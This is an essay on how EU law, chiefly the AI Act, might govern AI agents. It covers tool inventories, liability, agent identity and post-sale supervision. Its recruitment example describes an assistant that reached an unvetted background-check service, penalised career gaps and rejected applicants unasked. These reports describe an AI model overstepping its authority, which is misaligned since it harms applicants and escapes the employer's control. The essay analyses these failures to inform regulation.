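Scholars who write about agents mostly agree on the problems. An agent can drift into a high-risk use without anyone becoming its provider, nobody can assess a tool that the agent has not yet found, and there is no obvious moment to reassess an agent that changes gradually. They disagree about what to change, and so about who would have to act.

| What would change | Gap it targets | Legal instrument |
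| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretation of the Act | Unclear thresholds for a changed system or purpose | Commission guidelines |
| Compliance practice | Assessments that overlook what an agent can reach | None, though a delegated act could make an inventory compulsory |
| Division of tasks | Duties on companies that lack the knowledge to carry them out | Guidelines and the Code of Practice |
| High-risk classification | Highly autonomous agents with no listed purpose | Delegated act within Annex III's existing areas, otherwise an amendment |
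| Supervision | Reports that go out of date after the sale | Existing powers for some of it, an amendment for the rest |
| Identity | Actions that nobody can trace to a company | Technical standards, and probably new legislation |
| Liability | Harm for which nobody pays | Court decisions or new legislation |

### Clearer guidance on the current Act

Schnurr makes six recommendations, and the Commission could carry out nearly all of them through guidelines. Besides his tests for modifications, he wants guidance that is as easy to use for the engineers and product teams who change the systems as it is for lawyers. He would combine short rules with detailed examples.

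A general assistant that is not high-risk has never had a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare it with. Schnurr's most useful request for agents is that the guidelines explain when using such an assistant makes it high-risk, and when a company can use one in a sensitive area without that result. He would base the distinction on how much the assistant contributes to the outcome. An HR department could then know in advance whether it may use the assistant to summarise CVs.

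He also points out a conflict within Article 25. A vendor that clearly forbids high-risk use does not have to help a customer that ignores the ban. But the separate duty on suppliers in Article 25(4) has no such exception, so the same vendor may still have to help if its assistant becomes a component of someone else's hiring system.

Guidelines can only interpret the Act. If becoming a provider requires someone to modify the intended purpose, guidelines cannot make an agent's own choice count as a modification, and a court could reject a guideline to that effect. Schnurr also wants the guidance to stay flexible so that it doesn't become outdated, but this makes it less certain. For example, an engineer can quickly apply the rule "any new tool that receives personal data needs a reassessment", but would have to ask a lawyer whether a tool brings "new or greater risks".

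### A compliance routine built on an inventory

Nannini and colleagues propose twelve steps that providers can follow under existing law. Providers first determine how many AI systems their product contains, because an agent that delegates to three specialist agents could count as one system or four. The next steps cover the underlying model, classification, quality and risk management, data, oversight, security and other legislation. The last steps are the conformity assessment and monitoring for drift.

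The inventory of the agent's external actions comes at Step 9, although they call it the provider's foundational task. A provider would do better to start with it, since it cannot classify an agent at Step 2 without knowing what the agent can do. For each tool, the provider asks whether it:

- processes personal data;
- connects to a product or service covered by the Data Act, the EU's law on access to data from connected devices;
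- publishes or moderates content on a platform;
- operates in a regulated sector, such as medicine or finance.

For a weather service, the answer to all four questions would probably be no. For the background-check service, the answer to the first question would be yes, which brings in data-protection law. The four questions don't cover whether the tool's output could decide something about a person, which matters most in hiring. The wider inventory does cover this, because it must list everyone whose rights the agent can affect.

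Nannini and colleagues also want providers to decide, action by action, what an agent may do without human approval. If every payment needs approval, a routine invoice gets as much attention as a large transfer that only just avoids a sanctions check. A hiring assistant could send interview reminders without approval but would need it to reject a candidate.

They raise the main objection themselves, which is practical. They know of no off-the-shelf product that can manage permissions across hundreds of connected tools. They also find that common frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain and AutoGen, do not produce the audit trail they think Article 12 requires. Most engineering teams, they add, lack the competence to assess risks to fundamental rights. A small vendor might therefore complete all twelve steps on paper without changing its agent much.

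### Dividing the work between companies

The Future Society, a non-profit, published a report in 2025 that sorts safety measures by who should carry them out. Its co-author Staes-Polet explains the division in *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (2025), using the example of identifying risks. The model's maker identifies the broad ways an agent could cause harm, the system's provider works out more specific scenarios, and the deployer may only have to fill in a form. The report places particular responsibility on model makers because they have the most expertise and money.

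This would help an employer that cannot investigate a model itself. But a model maker with plenty of expertise may know nothing about the employer's vacancy or the tools its assistant has found. Nugteren, in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, would divide the work by what each company can see. Model makers would document how their models behave around other agents and say where they have not tested this. Providers and deployers would test the agent in its actual surroundings. (Nugteren works on responsible AI at Microsoft, which both makes models and sells agents.)

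Nugteren supports this with a 2024 experiment in which Jones and colleagues tested two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B. The models produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases when used together and in under 3% when used separately, so testing either one alone would have missed most of the danger.

The AI Office could assign these tasks through guidance. Gardhouse and Oueslati want it to specify which uses of a model in agents its maker must foresee, what counts as adequate protection against loss of control, and whether the maker is responsible for harm that arises only when agents interact. If the last question is left open, each company can reasonably assume that another is dealing with such harm.

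### Classifying agents by autonomy

Another group of proposals would make some agents high-risk whatever their purpose. Yousefi and colleagues propose a "Risk Jump", in which an agent that is autonomous enough becomes high-risk even if Annex III does not list its field. Nugteren thinks the Commission should seriously consider the idea when it reviews the annex, but she would also ask whether the agent can start tasks unprompted and how sensitive its tools are, since an agent that can only query a search engine is very different from one that can move money.

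This would stop vendors from avoiding the high-risk rules through careful wording. However, Nugteren suggests doing this through a delegated act, which Article 7 allows the Commission to use to add uses only within the eight areas Annex III already covers. A true Risk Jump would apply outside those areas, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act.

An agent with an open toolset can also change risk class as its tools change. If sensitive tools help to make an agent high-risk, the office assistant could become high-risk when it connects to the background-check service and stop being high-risk when it disconnects. The vendor would therefore have to classify the assistant by the most sensitive tool it could ever connect to. Almost every general agent would then be high-risk, including the many that mostly book meetings.

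### Supervising agents after the sale

Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act is wrong to base duties on the model or system, because an agent's risks also depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings. They consider two American laws that base duties on the developer instead, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act. Both cover only large developers, so a small company could sell a very capable agent without heavier duties.

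Gardhouse and colleagues would prefer to regulate the settings in which agents work, partly through contract law, tort law and financial regulation. For example, a rule that banks must confirm large payments with the account holder would work whichever agent requested the payment. They leave the details to future work, so this is more a direction for research than a proposal a legislature could adopt.

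Their ideas on supervision are more concrete. They would have the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already submit under the Act, which might reveal patterns that no single company could see. They also want regulators to have a continuous view of how agents behave instead of occasional reports. In October 2025, a policy committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists, similarly called for "continuous and dynamic" oversight, according to ACM's *Influential Policy Group Proposes Fundamental Rethinking of AI Regulation in Europe* (2025). In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) propose concentrating oversight on the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and passes work between them.

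Regulators could start pooling reports under their existing powers, but a continuous feed from deployers would probably need an amendment. Regulators would also need staff to review the feed. If 1,000 employers each gave the office assistant 100 tasks a day, checking one task in a thousand would mean 100 reviews a day for a single product. Stan counted 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit.

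Hiring more staff is difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues report that senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, while METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, pays $200,000 to $340,000. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice proposed 100 staff for the AI safety unit and 200 to implement the whole Act. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that better drafting alone cannot solve this problem.

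Noam Kolt, one of the three, had earlier approached agents through the common law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) identifies problems that also arise with human agents, including what the agent knows that its principal does not, how far its authority extends, and when it may delegate. The vacancy raises the question of authority, because a manager who asks a human assistant to "help fill the post" has not obviously authorised a criminal-records check.

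Kolt doubts that the usual remedies for agency problems, such as an employer's use of pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal, will work on AI agents. He proposes a strategy based on the principles of inclusivity, visibility and liability. Each principle still needs a rule to put it into effect.

### Giving agents an identity

Agent identifiers are one way to provide visibility. The Brussels think tank CEPS argues that EU digital identity law assumes that only people and organisations act online. CEPS's *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026) calls for "cryptographically anchored" identities for agents and secure protocols for their dealings with people. This work would start from eIDAS, the EU law on electronic identification and trust services.

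In practice, a trusted body could confirm who the employer is and give its assistant a digital key. The assistant would sign every request with the key, and the receiving service would check and store the signature. At 10:06, the signature would have shown the background-check service that an AI agent was asking on behalf of this employer. The service could then have refused the request or asked for dates of birth, which would have prevented the confusion between two women with the same name.

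Nugteren proposes similar identifiers and would add certificates stating an agent's tools, autonomy and data handling. European standards bodies could write the specifications, though she wants pilot projects first because the technology is immature. A certificate that lists tools would best suit agents with a closed toolset, since an agent with an open one could add tools that make its certificate outdated within minutes.

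An identifier shows which agents took part in a task, but not which of them caused a failure. Nugteren cites tests by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which automated methods named the agent responsible in 53.5% of cases and found the exact faulty step in only 14.2%. Human experts needed more than 30 hours to label the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of cases.

Privacy is the most serious objection. If a home assistant used the same identifier everywhere, a pharmacy, a mortgage lender and a childminding website could combine their records and learn a lot about the family. The assistant could use a different identifier for each service, with only the issuer able to link them. That would protect the family from the services but not from the issuer, so the law would have to limit when the issuer may reveal the link. An employer's agent raises less concern, because its identifier can identify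 the company without identifying the manager.

### Liability instead of prior approval

The law could make companies pay for the harm an agent does instead of approving the agent in advance. Liability in American law often depends on what someone intended, but Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that current AI agents do not have intentions as people do. A company could therefore escape liability by using an agent for something that an employee could not lawfully do.

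Legal scholars propose that courts presume an agent intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that courts judge the people and companies that design, host or use agents by objective standards, usually reasonable care. If a company used an agent for a job in which the law holds humans to a higher standard, such as trustee, the company would have to meet that higher standard.

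In one of Ayres and Balkin's examples, which resembles the mistaken fraud conviction, someone asks a language model to list a person's crimes and the model invents some. They compare the model to a badly designed product rather than a careless journalist. They argue that its designers should have chosen training material carefully, tested the model, filtered harmful output and kept updating the safeguards. The companies that pretrain, fine-tune and host a model would each have duties that match their role.

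This approach suits open toolsets in two ways. The duty of care continues after the sale, so a court would not have to decide whether a new tool made the agent a new product. Designers must also guard against foreseeable misuse, and a warning does not excuse a poor design. For example, a vendor could not avoid responsibility for an agent's use in hiring merely by excluding that use in its terms of service.

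Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that agents' conduct can be intentional. They cite experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed strategies, and they propose factors for deciding when a court should treat such conduct as intentional. According to the law firm Jones Walker, they would still hold people and institutions responsible, without making the agent a legal person. In practice, their proposal therefore differs from Ayres and Balkin's mostly in what must be proved. Ayres and Balkin's presumption is easier for an injured person to use, while a list of factors could require expensive expert evidence about how a particular agent worked.

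Both approaches need someone to sue. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan observes that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to rivers, have always acted through human officeholders, whom the law could find, question and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no identifiable human in that position, so she wants the debate to move from legal status to enforcement.

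American courts could develop much of this themselves. The EU would probably need new legislation, since the Commission withdrew its AI Liability Directive. Nannini and colleagues describe a July 2025 study for the European Parliament that recommended strict liability for high-risk AI, in a regulation that would apply uniformly across the EU. But limiting strict liability to high-risk systems would bring back the dispute about intended purpose, and a vendor that had excluded hiring from its system's stated uses might avoid that liability.

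*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 law review article, proposes applying the law earlier, by designing agents to obey it. An agent built this way might have refused to look up criminal convictions without legal authority. It would also have to know which country's law applied and whether there was an exception, and lawyers often disagree on such questions.

### Two proposals applied to the vacancy

The tool inventory and liability for lack of reasonable care would have changed different parts of the recruitment example. If the vendor had followed Nannini and colleagues' steps and blocked every tool outside the inventory until someone had reviewed it, the assistant would still have found and scored the 200 CVs, but its connection to the background-check service would have failed at 10:05. A reviewer would have seen that the service handled conviction data and would probably have refused it.

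The assistant would then have invited the five applicants with the highest scores. The woman the service confused with a convicted fraudster ranked fourth, so she would have had an interview. At least one of the five people actually invited ranked sixth or lower and would have lost their place.

The inventory would not have helped the applicant with a career gap. It would have listed the assistant's ability to run code on CVs, but not that the assistant would write a script deducting ten points for a gap. The vendor might have caught that in the separate bias testing step.

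Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, nothing would have stopped the assistant at 10:05, unless fear of a lawsuit had made the vendor or the employer more careful. The woman who ranked fourth would have missed her interview and then sued. The employer could not have argued that it did not know what the assistant was doing. A careful human assistant would have compared dates of birth, so the court would probably have expected the same of the software. The vendor would have had to explain why it let an unvetted service rule people out.

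Her compensation might not have justified the effort. Suppose the job paid €10,000 a year more than her current one, and each of the five people interviewed had an equal chance of getting it. Even if the court compensated her for losing that chance, she would receive €2,000 for one year's loss. If only one wronged applicant in ten found out and sued successfully, the employer's expected cost would be €200 per wronged applicant. That gives an employer little reason to test an assistant properly, though a large employer that repeated the mistake across many vacancies would pay more.

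Liability would work better in the shared-inbox case, where the assistant rejected applicants without being asked. A court could ask whether the employer was careless to let the assistant answer and archive job applications, and whether the vendor was careless to allow it. It would not need to identify a provider of a high-risk system.

### The case for leaving the law alone

Some lawyers and officials think legislators should do nothing yet. The AI Act already covers agents without naming any technology. Its definition of an AI system includes varying levels of autonomy, adaptiveness after deployment and effects on virtual environments. Nannini and colleagues explain that legislators don't have to update such a definition whenever the technology changes. The European Commission notes that people use the term "AI agent" inconsistently.

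A legal category for agents would create new disputes over what counts as an agent. If the law defined an agent as software that makes three tool calls without approval, a vendor could avoid the definition by having its product ask for confirmation after every second call. Users would soon click without reading, so the product would be no safer.

Most of the standards and much of the guidance for the current rules are also still to come, including the guidelines on the overlap with data-protection law promised in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Amending the high-risk rules before they apply would mean correcting failures that scholars have predicted but nobody has yet observed. Companies would also have to prepare for a second set of changes soon after the Digital Omnibus.

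Regulators can meanwhile enforce existing rules. Harshvardhan Pandit told Soares that regulators could check whether companies are keeping their commitments under the Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident and adding safeguards when a risk is no longer acceptable. These checks might achieve more in the next year than a bill still in committee.

The third argument is that rules written for today's agents may date quickly. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than three years before Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol, so a law drafted then to govern how software finds its tools would have missed the way many agents now do it. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson objects more generally to "future proofing" the law against new technology, and thinks it is "the future that needs protection from the law". Deven Desai and Mark Riedl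 of the Georgia Institute of Technology would rely on computer science instead of new rules modelled on human agents. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that the technical links between an AI agent and its developer may already constrain the AI agent more strongly than the law constrains a human agent.

These arguments are strongest against detailed rules about a particular design. A rule requiring a person to approve irreversible actions would take much longer to become outdated than a rule naming a specific protocol. Technical constraints also work only if companies install them, and a vendor has a reason not to if its customers want speed.

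Waiting for guidance could resolve some questions, such as how much an assistant may do in an HR department before it becomes high-risk. But guidance cannot impose duties on tool operators that the Act leaves out, or create a provider where the Act recognises none. Delay is also risky, because Nannini and colleagues expect the first standards to set interpretations that will be hard to reverse in later versions.

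The EU can amend the Act quickly when it wants to. The Digital Omnibus took less than eight months to go from the Commission's proposal to the final regulation, which weakens the argument for legislating before the evidence is available. But the Omnibus mostly postponed and simplified duties, and governments and companies are likely to resist new duties for longer.
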